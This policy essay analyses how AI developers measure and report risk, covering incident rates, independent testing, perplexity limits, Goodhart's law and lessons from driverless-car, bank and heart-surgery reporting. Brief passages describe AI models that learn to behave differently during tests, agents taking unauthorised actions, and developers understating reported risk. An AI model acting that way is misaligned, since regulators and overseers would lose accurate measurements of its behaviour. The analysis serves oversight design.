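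SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The EU Code calls for a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. A developer can satisfy either provision with a general description, so Zhu proposes requiring a list of every material change and its direction. A marked-up copy would take almost no effort to produce and would show every edit, but readers would have to work out which edits matter. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of most revisions, but it did not publish one for its largest revision. Zhu found that Anthropic's account of that revision did not clearly identify 58 of 86 material changes.

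### Incidents and the number of opportunities

Suppose developer A reports 10 incidents in 1 million AI agent runs over a quarter, and developer B reports 20 incidents in 10 million runs. B has twice as many incidents but a much lower rate, 2 per million runs compared with A's 10. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because the 95% intervals are about 5 to 18 per million for A and 1.2 to 3.1 for B.

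Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls the missing count of opportunities for harm the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. If reported harms double in a year, systems may be failing more often, people may be using them twice as much, or companies may be getting better at finding and reporting failures. Regulators largely avoid this problem with self-driving cars because they know how many miles the cars drive and can calculate crashes per million miles. For most other uses of AI, nobody collects a comparable measure of use.

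Knowing the number of runs doesn't solve the problem of detection. Suppose A and B each catch half of their incidents, and both then install monitors that catch them all. A now reports 20 incidents and B reports 40, so their rates double to 20 and 4 per million runs even though their agents behave exactly as before. The ratio between the companies is still five to one, because their detection improved equally. But suppose instead that A had been catching every incident all along and B only one in five. When B installs the better monitors, its count rises from 20 to 100 and its rate to 10 per million, the same as A's. A better estimate of the true rate is

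incident rate = incidents found ÷ (number of runs × share of incidents found)

A company can stage incidents to estimate what share it finds. If its monitors catch 40 of 50 staged incidents, the estimate is 80%, although real incidents may be harder to spot.

The comparison also depends on whether use is measured in runs or hours. Suppose company A had 10 incidents in 1 million agent runs and company B had 20 in 10 million. A's rate per run is five times B's. But if A's runs last ten hours on average and B's last one, both companies' agents worked for 10 million hours, and B's rate per hour is twice A's. Santoro finds the same difficulty in hospitals, where the denominator could be every prediction an AI system makes, every decision a doctor makes with its help, or every patient visit that involves it at all. A regulator could require companies to report both runs and hours, but companies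 may not want competitors to learn how much they use their agents, which is a reason to file these totals confidentially.

Finally, companies have to agree on what to count before their figures can be compared. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that OpenAI introduced its own disclosure framework on 16 September and described six previously unreported incidents. Under the framework, researchers report incidents to senior safety leaders, who decide whether to investigate further. OpenAI acknowledged that the industry has no explicit standard for what developers should disclose. Without one, a company that discloses six incidents may only be defining incidents more broadly than one that discloses two.

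### A common template

The easiest remedy is to have every developer fill in the same form. STREAM shows which details of a test the form could cover, and a regulator could add the components of the code share, the number of agent runs and a list of changes to the safety framework. The main drawbacks would be the staff time required and the risk of revealing useful details to competitors.

A form produces comparable figures only if it requires figures and defines them. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* gives AI developers the same questions but lets them answer in prose. One developer answers a question by naming the government institutes and private groups that have tested its models and referring the reader to a system card. A reader would struggle to compare this answer with another company's.

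A regulator could make the form more useful by asking each developer to test one downloadable model alongside its own. Suppose the shared model scores 50% with A's harness and 40% with B's. If A's own model leads B's by 12 points, the official has reason to suspect that most of the lead comes from the harness. The correction would be rough, because a harness can suit one model better than another. Costa similarly recommends that testers comparing results over time keep running the same downloadable models, so that a change in the test shows up in their scores.

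### An independent tester

An independent body could run the same test on every developer's model, with the same supporting software and a fixed budget. Costa cites an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, published by CAISI in May 2026. CAISI fixed the supporting software, controlled how much text the model could process and generate, and reported the cost. The budget matters because some models gain much more than others from extra computing, so a comparison at $1 a task can produce a different ranking from one at $10.

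OpenAI's June blueprint would make CAISI's evaluations mandatory for the most capable models. Zvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* reproduces a summary in which CAISI would "conduct evaluations and recommend mitigations" but could not approve or block a release. CAISI could still give officials scores that they could compare directly across developers.

Such a body would need expert staff, computing power and early access to valuable models, and that access would increase the number of people who could leak or steal them. A developer's engineers also know their model best, so an outside tester may fail to draw out everything it can do. The Institute for Security and Technology warns in its mark-up of the blueprint that the certified assessors the plan relies on do not exist yet, and that the plan compresses several years of work into single sentences.

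Independent testing is also weakest on automated research. A forum post, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, points out that self-improvement was the only risk category in the GPT-5.5 system card with no outside evaluator. An outside body would need little help from the developer to test how good a model is at research tasks, but it would need access to the company's records and staff to find out how much research the model does there.

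### OpenAI's call for shared measures

Test results from one national body may not match another's. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September 2026, called for "common measurements and incident reporting protocols for better collective action", led by the United States. In another September statement, OpenAI promised to advocate "compatible international approaches to measuring capabilities" and to start a voluntary effort with other developers whether or not governments support it.

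Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI's argument that standards can create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence" and agreed baselines for safeguards. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*, the standards could cover capabilities, progress towards recursive self-improvement, human oversight of automated research, and incidents. Common severity levels and reporting thresholds for incidents would be especially useful because officials could then count the same events at every company.

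The standards would not require licences or approval before release. InfoCom, a Greek news site, reports that each government would decide whether and how to put the standards into law. This should make agreement easier, but countries that share a measure of AI progress could still disagree about what level should trigger action. Negotiations among a dozen governments would also take time, and might produce only what the least willing participant would accept. OpenAI also has an interest in the outcome, because shared rules would keep it from falling behind less cautious competitors, and it would be one of the few participants with the expertise to write them.

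Two months later, OpenAI proposed a particular measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Models read text as tokens, and the usual way to report the result is

log-perplexity = −average of log(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

OpenAI tested how well its models predicted samples of its own code that it had kept out of their training data. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to solve open mathematics problems. Lower values mean better predictions. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the last model typically gave the right token a probability of about 47%, compared with 37% for GPT-3.5. Pachocki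 wants developers to agree on a perplexity limit, along with other measurements, and not to cross it until they can monitor AI better.

Perplexity suits comparisons over time because it gives fine-grained results and doesn't max out at 100% like a test score. Comparing developers is harder, partly because their models can split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total error of 200, but one splits it into 250 tokens and the other into 200. The first will have an average error of 0.8 per token and the second 1.0, a difference more than twice the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, but the comparison would still favor a company that had trained its model on text more like the test.

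Perplexity also misses much of what makes a model capable. Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though they came out almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason at length. Perplexity doesn't capture those gains, so a limit based on it alone would have missed them.

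InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that outsiders can't check OpenAI's values because the company tests its models on its own private code. If OpenAI published the code, other companies' models could train on it, which would make the test invalid. An independent body could run every developer's model on a secret text of its own, but developers would have to give it access to models they normally keep private. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* found no comparable figures from other developers.

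The flaws in any prescribed test, whether it measures perplexity or software repairs, would affect the results of every company that used it. If four developers use four tests with unrelated flaws, the errors partly cancel out in an average, and a disagreement between the tests can reveal a mistake, but neither happens when they all use the same test. METR's correction in March, for example, lowered the time horizons of several companies' models together. A shared mistake of that kind may leave the ranking intact, but it can cause every developer to be wrongly classified as above or below a legal threshold. A regulator could reduce this risk by requiring results from both the common test and one the developer chose, although developers would then have to pay for two tests.

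## How a reporting duty changes conduct, with evidence from other industries

When a law prescribes a test, developers know about it in advance and can prepare for it. Errors in a voluntarily reported figure come mostly from the measurement and from the choice to publish it. When a company must report the figure and something it cares about depends on the result, its response to the requirement becomes another source of error.

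### When a measure becomes a target

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships tend to break down once officials use them for control. Goodhart's law extends this to any measure that people treat as a target.

*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, by Gasser and colleagues in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that AI is unusually exposed to the distortion that comes from pursuing higher test scores. Teachers who want higher scores have to change their lessons, whereas AI test results can feed directly into training, which adjusts the model towards whatever raises the score. This can distort the results without anyone planning or noticing it. OpenAI disclosed that several standard tests had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data, and Meta's report on Llama 2 described similar leaks. Later gains on those tests reflected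 both real improvement and familiarity with the questions.

Volkswagen engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over. An AI model that recognises tests could similarly learn to behave differently during them, without any engineer intending it.

Gasser and colleagues want every major evaluation framework to have a sunset clause, so that a metric lapses unless someone shows that it still works. Regulators would watch for sudden saturation, scores that bunch together at the top, and test gains that don't appear in real use. Gasser and colleagues consider the decay of metrics inevitable, but their examples don't establish this, because the leaked tests were public and a regulator could keep its questions secret. Even if they are right, a metric that works for three years may be worth requiring for that long.

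Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) showed in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* how much should depend on a measure when people also do valuable work that nobody measures. In a simplified form of their result, with one measured and one unmeasured task,

best strength of reward = (*B*₁ − *k* × *B*₂) / (1 + *N*)

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured task and the unmeasured task, respectively. *k* is how much unmeasured effort people give up for each extra unit of measured effort. *N* grows with the measure's random error and with people's dislike of risk.

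Suppose a developer's safety team can either improve its results on the tests in a quarterly report or search for dangers that no test covers. If each task is worth 1 and *k* is 0.8, the numerator is 0.2, so the reward should be a fifth of what it would be if the tasks didn't compete for time. If the search is worth 1.5 instead, the numerator is −0.2, and any reward for better test results does harm.

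Random error appears only in the denominator, so by itself it is a reason to weaken the consequences attached to a figure, but never to remove them entirely. Removing them can make sense when measured and unmeasured work compete for people's effort. The model assumes that people do some of the unmeasured work without a reward, which seems right for most safety researchers.

### Choosing the method, or not measuring

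A law that leaves the method open, as SB 53 does, lets a company choose a favourable one. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU Code calls for "state of the art" methods but that specialists don't agree on what these are.

Freedom to choose how to measure a risk can turn random error into bias. Suppose a company has five equally defensible ways to estimate how often its model takes unauthorised actions, each with an independent random error whose standard deviation is two percentage points. If the company picks one method in advance, its estimate will be right on average. If it tries all five and reports the lowest result, it will understate the rate by about 2.3 points on average. With a standard deviation of half a point, the understatement would be only 0.6 points, so companies have more room to understate the rate when their methods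 are less precise.

A company can end up favoring methods that produce welcome results without being dishonest, because staff may look harder for mistakes when a result is unwelcome. A regulator can prevent this by requiring the company to name its method before the test or to file every result it obtained. METR took the second approach with GPT-5.6 Sol when it published all three time horizons.

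A company can also avoid reporting bad news by not looking for it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) warns that pressure to publish information about internal governance could discourage developers from examining their own practices closely. SB 53 may add to that pressure because it requires a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a developer that makes fewer assessments has less to summarise. Similarly, better monitoring raises the number of incidents a developer has to report.

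Charnock and colleagues would start with four disclosures that they think bring large benefits with little burden on companies. In three of them, a company describes which behaviours it monitors and how it would respond, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones, and what safeguards it uses internally. The fourth is a figure, the share of changes to its training process that a human expert reviews. Starting with this short list makes companies less tempted to measure less, since they can hardly avoid knowing most of the answers.

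### Vague wording

A precise statement is easier to prove false than a vague one. If a developer writes that its model took unauthorised actions in 47 of 1,000 trials and the logs show 74, a prosecutor has a simple case. If the developer writes that such actions were "uncommon", the prosecutor has to argue about what the word means. A ban on misleading statements could therefore lead lawyers to remove numbers from disclosures, unless the law requires them.

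Frontier developers sometimes make their language vaguer. For example, Google DeepMind dropped the 2x figure from its threshold for accelerated research, though nobody has shown that it did so out of fear of liability.

Evidence from securities law suggests that liability doesn't always make companies vaguer. A 1995 US law protects companies from private lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, if the forecasts come with meaningful cautionary statements. Nelson and Pritchard (2016), in *Carrot or Stick?*, found that companies at greater risk of lawsuits disclosed more risk factors, updated them more and described them in more readable language. After the SEC made these disclosures mandatory, the companies at lower risk improved theirs and the gap narrowed. The law's protection for specific warnings probably explains why the companies at greater risk were clearer. Without it, the threat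 of lawsuits might have made them vaguer.

### The date of the report

Attaching new reporting duties to a model's release would be convenient, because most AI reporting already happens then, but companies are usually in a hurry to release and their staff would tend to do any additional assessment quickly and badly. A duty tied to release would also not cover a model that the company uses internally for months beforehand, and it could encourage a company to keep its best model private for longer.

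A fixed schedule avoids these problems. Charnock and colleagues propose a report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's internal use of AI changes significantly. They acknowledge that such changes may be frequent, which could lead companies to rush their reports or report improperly. They also mention a proposal to scale the length of each report to the change in risk, so a company whose systems had barely changed could mostly reaffirm its last report.

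Companies can also change their activity shortly before a fixed reporting date to improve their figures. Charnock and colleagues suggest disclosing the share of internal AI computing that runs on internal models, averaged over the month before publication. A company whose share is 30% for two months could move work elsewhere in the third, bringing the share down to 10%, and report 10% even though its quarterly average is 23%. A rule could require the average and the highest daily value over the whole quarter, so that companies would gain little by lowering the share only in the final month.

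### How strong the incentives are

Charnock and colleagues think that developers "face only weak incentives to mislead". The safety frameworks that developers publish under SB 53 create a written record that regulators can use if a safety claim later proves incomplete or false. Charnock and colleagues also expect some good effects on conduct. They cite research in which employees worked better when they expected an audit, and they think developers may compete to look the most responsible.

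A record deters a company only if someone is likely to discover the truth. Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders can't easily confirm a report without access to the internal models, and that a developer could understate its risks. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, so most of the deterrence would have to come from the loss of trust. Their argument is also much stronger for false statements than for the other responses, because a developer can report the lowest of five defensible estimates without saying anything false.

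AI reporting laws are too new to show which effects dominate. Reporting duties in three other industries have existed long enough for researchers to compare the reported figures with what actually happened.

### Driverless cars in California

From 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing driverless cars to report each year how far the cars drove themselves and how often they "disengaged". The former rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode when the technology failed or when safety required the test driver to take over. The rule didn't cover simulations, private roads or driving in other states. It also excluded cars in commercial service under a deployment permit, so a company's reports covered less of its driving once it began to serve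 the public.

The first reports covered October 2014 to November 2015. The counts and distances below come from Government Technology's *Self Driving Cars in California Handed Control to Human Drivers Thousands of Times*:

| Company | Miles driven | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 424,331 | 341 | 1,244 |
| Volkswagen | 14,945 | 260 | 57 |
| Delphi | 16,662 | 405 | 41 |
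| Nissan | 1,485 | 106 | 14 |
| Bosch | 935 | 625 | 1.5 |
| Mercedes-Benz | 1,337 | 967 | 1.4 |

Google's figure is 900 times that of Mercedes-Benz, a gap too large to be random error, since chance would typically move a count of 341 by only about 5%. Google's cars were probably better, but nobody could tell how much of the gap came from the cars and how much from the roads, the drivers' caution and each company's way of counting.

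In mid-2018, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019), Apple stopped reporting all disengagements and began to report only "important" ones, which might have led to an accident or a traffic violation. Its cars had one disengagement every 2,005 miles under the new definition, compared with one every 1.1 miles in the full data. The change of definition improved the figure about 1,800-fold, twice the gap between Google and Mercedes-Benz.

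Cruise, owned by General Motors, split its 2019 figures in two because it had upgraded its cars and changed its testing procedures. VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports* gives 43 disengagements in 328,285 miles for the first half of the year and 25 in 502,755 for the second. The rate fell from one every 7,635 miles to one every 20,110, a larger drop than chance would plausibly produce. The figures don't show which change caused the drop, because both happened at once.

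People used the disengagement reports to compare companies, although the DMV warned against it. The reports were the only standardised public measure of the technology in the United States, according to Claims Journal (2020). Companies also used them when it suited them. In 2019 Waymo, Google's former driverless-car project, announced that its disengagement rate had halved and wrote that the reports helped the state understand how well a self-driving car was doing its job (Waymo, 2019). A year later, with Cruise close behind, Waymo dismissed the metric as offering no "relevant insights" into what its system could do.

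The duty gave companies reasons to change how they tested. In Stanford CIS's *Everyone hates California’s self-driving car reports*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith points out that a company could improve its reported rate by driving easy motorway miles in California and doing its real testing elsewhere. Chris Urmson, who ran the driverless-car company Aurora, told Claims Journal that test drivers might hesitate to switch on the autonomous mode in a difficult spot. The company would then lose the miles it could learn most from. Arizona and Florida became centres of testing partly because they had no disclosure rules.

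This evidence is suggestive but fairly thin. Smith describes what a company could do, Urmson had an interest in weakening the rule, and Arizona had other attractions. The differences in definition are much better documented than any gaming, and they were enough to make the comparisons nearly useless. Most of the harm therefore came from bias, because each company used its own counting rule. Incentives probably made it worse, and noise mattered little.

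The reports were still useful for other purposes. Companies had to describe the cause of each disengagement, and the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used these descriptions to classify why automated driving fails. Researchers cited in *Could Disengagement Reports Indicate Evolution of Autonomous Vehicles?* (2025) analysed 5,731 records from 2022 and 2023 and found that people initiated 86% of the disengagements. The 2025 study itself found fewer disengagements even though the vehicles drove farther, which suggests progress, but the reporting was too inconsistent to support a firm conclusion.

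Favarò, in *Autonomous vehicles' disengagements*, used reports from 2014 to 2017 to identify several shortcomings of California's disengagement reporting rule. The California DMV abolished the rule on 28 April 2026. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department explained that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" and described the old rule as covering any deactivation, even a routine or precautionary one. The rule's text was narrower, so companies had good reason to be unsure what to count.

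Companies must now report several more specific events, which California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes:

- a car without a driver that stops in a traffic lane and needs a person to drive it away
- a test driver who takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably
- hard braking during tests, on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles an hour
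- every crash, in the format that federal regulators use
- total miles driven

The reporting rules now cover cars in commercial service for everything except braking. The DMV previously learned of stranded cars only from the news and social media, so reports of these incidents give it information it lacked. The braking rule is the most precise. It applies when a car slows by at least 3 metres per second and brakes harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. An examiner can check this from the car's sensors without asking why the car braked.

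Even so, a company could limit how hard its cars brake to stay under the reporting threshold. A car travelling at 35 miles an hour needs about 17.5 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared, but 25 metres if its software limits braking to 4.9. Crash reports give some protection, because cars that braked too gently would probably hit more things. Several measures are harder to game than one if gaming one makes another worse, and Gasser and colleagues recommend using several measures for AI too.

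In October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after another driver had knocked her into its path. California's DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging. Cruise never got its driverless permit back, and General Motors stopped funding it the next year. If the claims were right, the risk of losing its permit and funding did not stop Cruise from misrepresenting the crash, although the truth came out within weeks.

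### Banks and value-at-risk

Banks that trade in financial markets publish their value-at-risk (VaR), an estimate of how much they could lose. A one-day 99% VaR of $10 million means the bank should lose more than $10 million on only one trading day in a hundred. A day with a larger loss is called an exception. Unlike most estimates of AI risk, VaR can be tested quickly, because the bank learns its actual profit or loss the same day.

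From the late 1990s, international rules let banks use their own VaR models to calculate how much capital they had to hold against trading losses. The requirement was based on VaR times a multiplier of at least three. If a bank had five or more exceptions in 250 trading days, the multiplier rose in steps, reaching four at ten exceptions.

These rules gave banks a reason to understate VaR but penalized them for doing so. Suppose a bank's true VaR is $10 million and it reports $8 million. If its trading results follow a normal distribution, it will have about eight exceptions a year instead of 2.5, and its multiplier will rise from 3 to 3.75. It will then need $30 million of capital (3.75 × 8), the same as if it had reported its true VaR (3 × 10). The penalty cancels the gain only after the exceptions have accumulated, so a bank that is short of capital still benefits in the meantime.

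Most banks overstated their risk in normal times. *Do Banks Overstate Their Value-at-Risk?* (Pérignon, Deng and Wang, 2008) examined the six largest Canadian banks over 7,354 trading days. If the banks' figures had been accurate, losses would have exceeded the reported value-at-risk on about 74 of those days, but they did so on only two. The paper attributes this partly to extreme caution and partly to models that gave too little credit for diversification, the tendency of losses in one business to coincide with gains in another. *How Accurate Are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2002) also found that the figures of six large US banks were generally conservative, and that a simple statistical model based only on past trading results predicted risk at least as well as the banks' own models.

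O'Brien and Szerszeń (2014), two Federal Reserve economists, found that large US banks' VaR was highly conservative before the financial crisis but not during it. During the crisis the banks had far too many exceptions, often close together, because their models adjusted slowly to more turbulent markets. A reader who had learned from the quiet years that a bank's VaR overstated its risk would have been misled into underestimating that risk in the crisis.

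Incentives also played a part. *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) found that banks had substantially more exceptions in the quarter after their equity capital fell, especially when the whole financial system was under stress. Steps in the capital rules make understatement more profitable for some banks than for others, and the paper found more understatement where it was more profitable. This is the best evidence from any of the three industries that a reported risk figure can become least reliable when it matters most. The fear about AI developers is similar, that they will understate automation most when it is rising fastest.

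Changing the method of measurement can greatly alter a reported risk figure. In April 2012, JPMorgan Chase used a new model to report an average value at risk (VaR) of $67 million for its Chief Investment Office. Four weeks later it abandoned the model and restated the figure as $129 million. The office lost more than $6 billion that year.

Random error made inaccurate VaR figures harder to police. A bank with a perfectly accurate VaR has about an 11% chance of five or more exceptions (days when losses exceed VaR) in 250 days, while a bank whose losses exceed its VaR twice as often as they should has a 44% chance of fewer than five. The main causes of harm, though, were a bias towards caution in quiet years and, in the crisis, slow models combined with the temptation to save capital.

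Researchers disagree about how much readers could learn from banks' value-at-risk (VaR) figures. In *How Informative Are Value-at-Risk Disclosures?*, Jorion (2002) found that the VaR of a small group of US banks predicted how much their trading revenue would vary. In *The Level and Quality of Value-at-Risk Disclosure by Commercial Banks*, Pérignon and Smith (2010) studied a wider sample and found that banks disclosed more between 1996 and 2005, but their VaR figures did not become more accurate. They also found that the most common method of calculating VaR revealed very little about future volatility.

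The banks' annual reports made the errors visible by including daily results alongside the predictions, and Pérignon, Deng and Wang took their data from these reports. AI developers could create a similar record by forecasting a measurable quantity, such as the number of serious incidents their agents will cause next quarter, and later filing the forecast beside the result.

### Heart surgery in New York and Pennsylvania

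New York began to publish hospitals' death rates after coronary bypass surgery in December 1990, and later published rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania followed in 1992. Hospitals that treat sicker patients will have more deaths, so New York adjusted each rate:

adjusted death rate = (actual deaths ÷ expected deaths) × state average

A statistical model calculated the expected deaths from each patient's age and illnesses, as the hospital had recorded them.

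Hannan, Kilburn and colleagues (1994), in *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State*, reported that the death rate adjusted for how sick patients were fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992, from 4.17% to 2.45%. The actual death rate fell by only 21%, from 3.52% to 2.78%. More than half of the improvement in the adjusted rate therefore came from a rise in expected deaths, because hospitals recorded their patients as sicker.

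*Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons* (Green and Wintfeld, 1995) found that between 1989 and 1991 the recorded share of bypass patients with chronic lung disease rose from 6.9% to 17.4%, and the share with congestive heart failure rose from 1.7% to 7.6%. Patients may have been sicker, but illness is unlikely to have changed that fast, and hospitals had also changed how they recorded it. Some hospitals may have exaggerated, and others may only have begun to record conditions they had previously ignored.

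Surgeons could also improve their death rates by avoiding risky patients. Suppose a hospital operates on 90 ordinary patients, of whom 2% die, and 10 very sick ones, of whom 12% die. Its death rate is 3%. If it turns the 10 away, the rate falls to 2%. But if a quarter of those 10 die without surgery, expected deaths among all 100 people rise from 3 to 4.3. A perfect adjustment for illness would remove the incentive, but surgeons can see things about a patient that the adjustment doesn't include.

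Schneider and Epstein (1996) surveyed Pennsylvania doctors in *Influence of Cardiac-Surgery Performance Reports on Referral Practices and Access to Care*. Of the cardiologists, 59% said it had become harder to find surgeons for severely ill patients who needed a bypass, and 63% of the heart surgeons said they were less willing to operate on such patients.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) tested whether this had happened in *Is More Information Better?*. A study of surgical patients alone can't show who was turned away, so they looked at elderly Medicare patients who had suffered a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery. Hospitals can choose whom to operate on but not who has a heart attack. Using national data from 1987 to 1994, they calculated

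effect of report cards = change in New York and Pennsylvania − change in other states

The subtraction removes national trends, such as better surgical techniques, as long as these affected all states equally.

The report cards raised a heart attack patient's chance of having a bypass within a year by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, compared with an average of about 13%. The additional surgery went to healthier patients, so bypass patients were less ill on average than before, as measured by how much hospital care they had needed in the year before surgery. Patients and hospitals were better matched, which was one of the aims, but spending rose and sicker patients had worse outcomes. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards made patients and society worse off, at least in the short run.

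Peterson, DeLong and colleagues (1998) had reached a more favorable conclusion in *The Effects of New York's Bypass Surgery Provider Profiling on Access to Care and Patient Outcomes in the Elderly*. Deaths within 30 days of a bypass fell by 33% among New York's Medicare patients and by 19% nationally. They also found no increase in New Yorkers leaving the state for surgery. The two studies can be reconciled because deaths after surgery can fall both when hospitals improve and when surgeons choose healthier patients. Only Dranove and colleagues' comparison of heart attack patients can separate these two causes.

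When surgeons' death rates were published, most of the harm came from the incentive to avoid risky patients, and random error strengthened that incentive. A surgeon with a true death rate of 3% has an 8% chance of six or more deaths in 100 operations, which would make the published rate at least twice the true one. A few risky patients could therefore damage a good surgeon's reputation. Publication still seems to have led some hospitals to improve, and it gave patients information they hadn't had before.

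An AI regulator could follow the 2003 study and measure a group that the developer doesn't select. If a developer reports how often its agents misbehave only in projects it has classed as high-risk, it can improve the figure by moving projects out of that class. Measuring a random sample of all agent activity would prevent this.

### Rules that limit the harm

Confidential filing weakens the incentives that come from public embarrassment, though the regulator may still dislike what it reads. Charnock and colleagues argue that developers accept closer and more open scrutiny when reviewers keep their findings private. A confidential report also gives competitors no new reason to race. In heart surgery, keeping death rates confidential would have reduced the pressure on surgeons to avoid sick patients, but patients would not have been able to see the rates.

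Secrecy also makes bias harder to detect. In the bank studies, outside researchers could read the VaR figures and discovered that they were biased. If only a regulator had seen them, the discovery would have depended on the regulator's staff. A law could require confidential filings to be published after a year or two, when most of the commercial secrets would be stale but researchers could still compare the companies' estimates with what had happened.

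Aviation has the best-known protection for honest reports. Since 1976, pilots and others have been able to report safety problems in confidence to NASA, which removes their names. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty, though it may still record a violation it discovers separately. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The reports are useful for finding hazards but not for calculating how common they are, because people choose whether to file them.

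A similar protection for AI developers would cover a figure that turned out wrong even though the method was reasonable. SB 53's good-faith exception and ARI's blueprint both do something like this. But a developer can choose whichever reasonable method gives the most favourable result and still appear to be acting in good faith. To prevent this, a law could protect only developers that file every estimate they calculated and explain why they prefer one.

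A duty to correct errors works only if the penalty for admitting them is small. Suppose a company finds an old error, and admitting it brings a $1 million fine. If the company stays silent, the regulator has a one-in-five chance of finding the error and would then fine it $2 million. Silence costs $400,000 on average, so the company will be tempted to keep quiet. If there were no fine for admitting the error, the company would do better to correct it. The law could require companies to correct an error within a few weeks of finding it and to restate figures for earlier periods, so that a change of method doesn't look like a trend. It would also have to punish companies that knowingly left errors uncorrected. Otherwise, correction without a fine would let companies report carelessly the first time.

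The most important protection may be a ban on penalties triggered by a number alone. The regulator could question or inspect a company because of a high rate of unauthorised actions, but could fine or restrict it only after finding something else, such as missing safeguards. The reward for a better number would then be lower, as it should be under Holmström and Milgrom's formula when measured work competes with unmeasured work. The bank rules gave supervisors some of this discretion. When a bank had five to nine exceptions, they could consider whether bad luck or a bad model was the cause before raising the multiplier.

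Until 2026, California's DMV could only suspend or revoke a driverless car company's permit, and it rarely did. It can now ask the company for information about an incident and, if necessary, limit its fleet, area or hours, or require a human driver in the car. The DMV can lift these limits once the company submits data showing that it has fixed the problem. A company has less reason to fear reporting an incident accurately if it expects the DMV to ask questions before shutting it down.

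The ban would have to allow thresholds that a developer sets for itself. If a developer promises in its safety framework to strengthen safeguards once a test score passes 60%, a regulator should be able to hold it to that promise, even though a number triggers it. The developer would then have some incentive to keep the score just below 60%, but this would be much harder if an inspector could rerun the test or see the results of every run.
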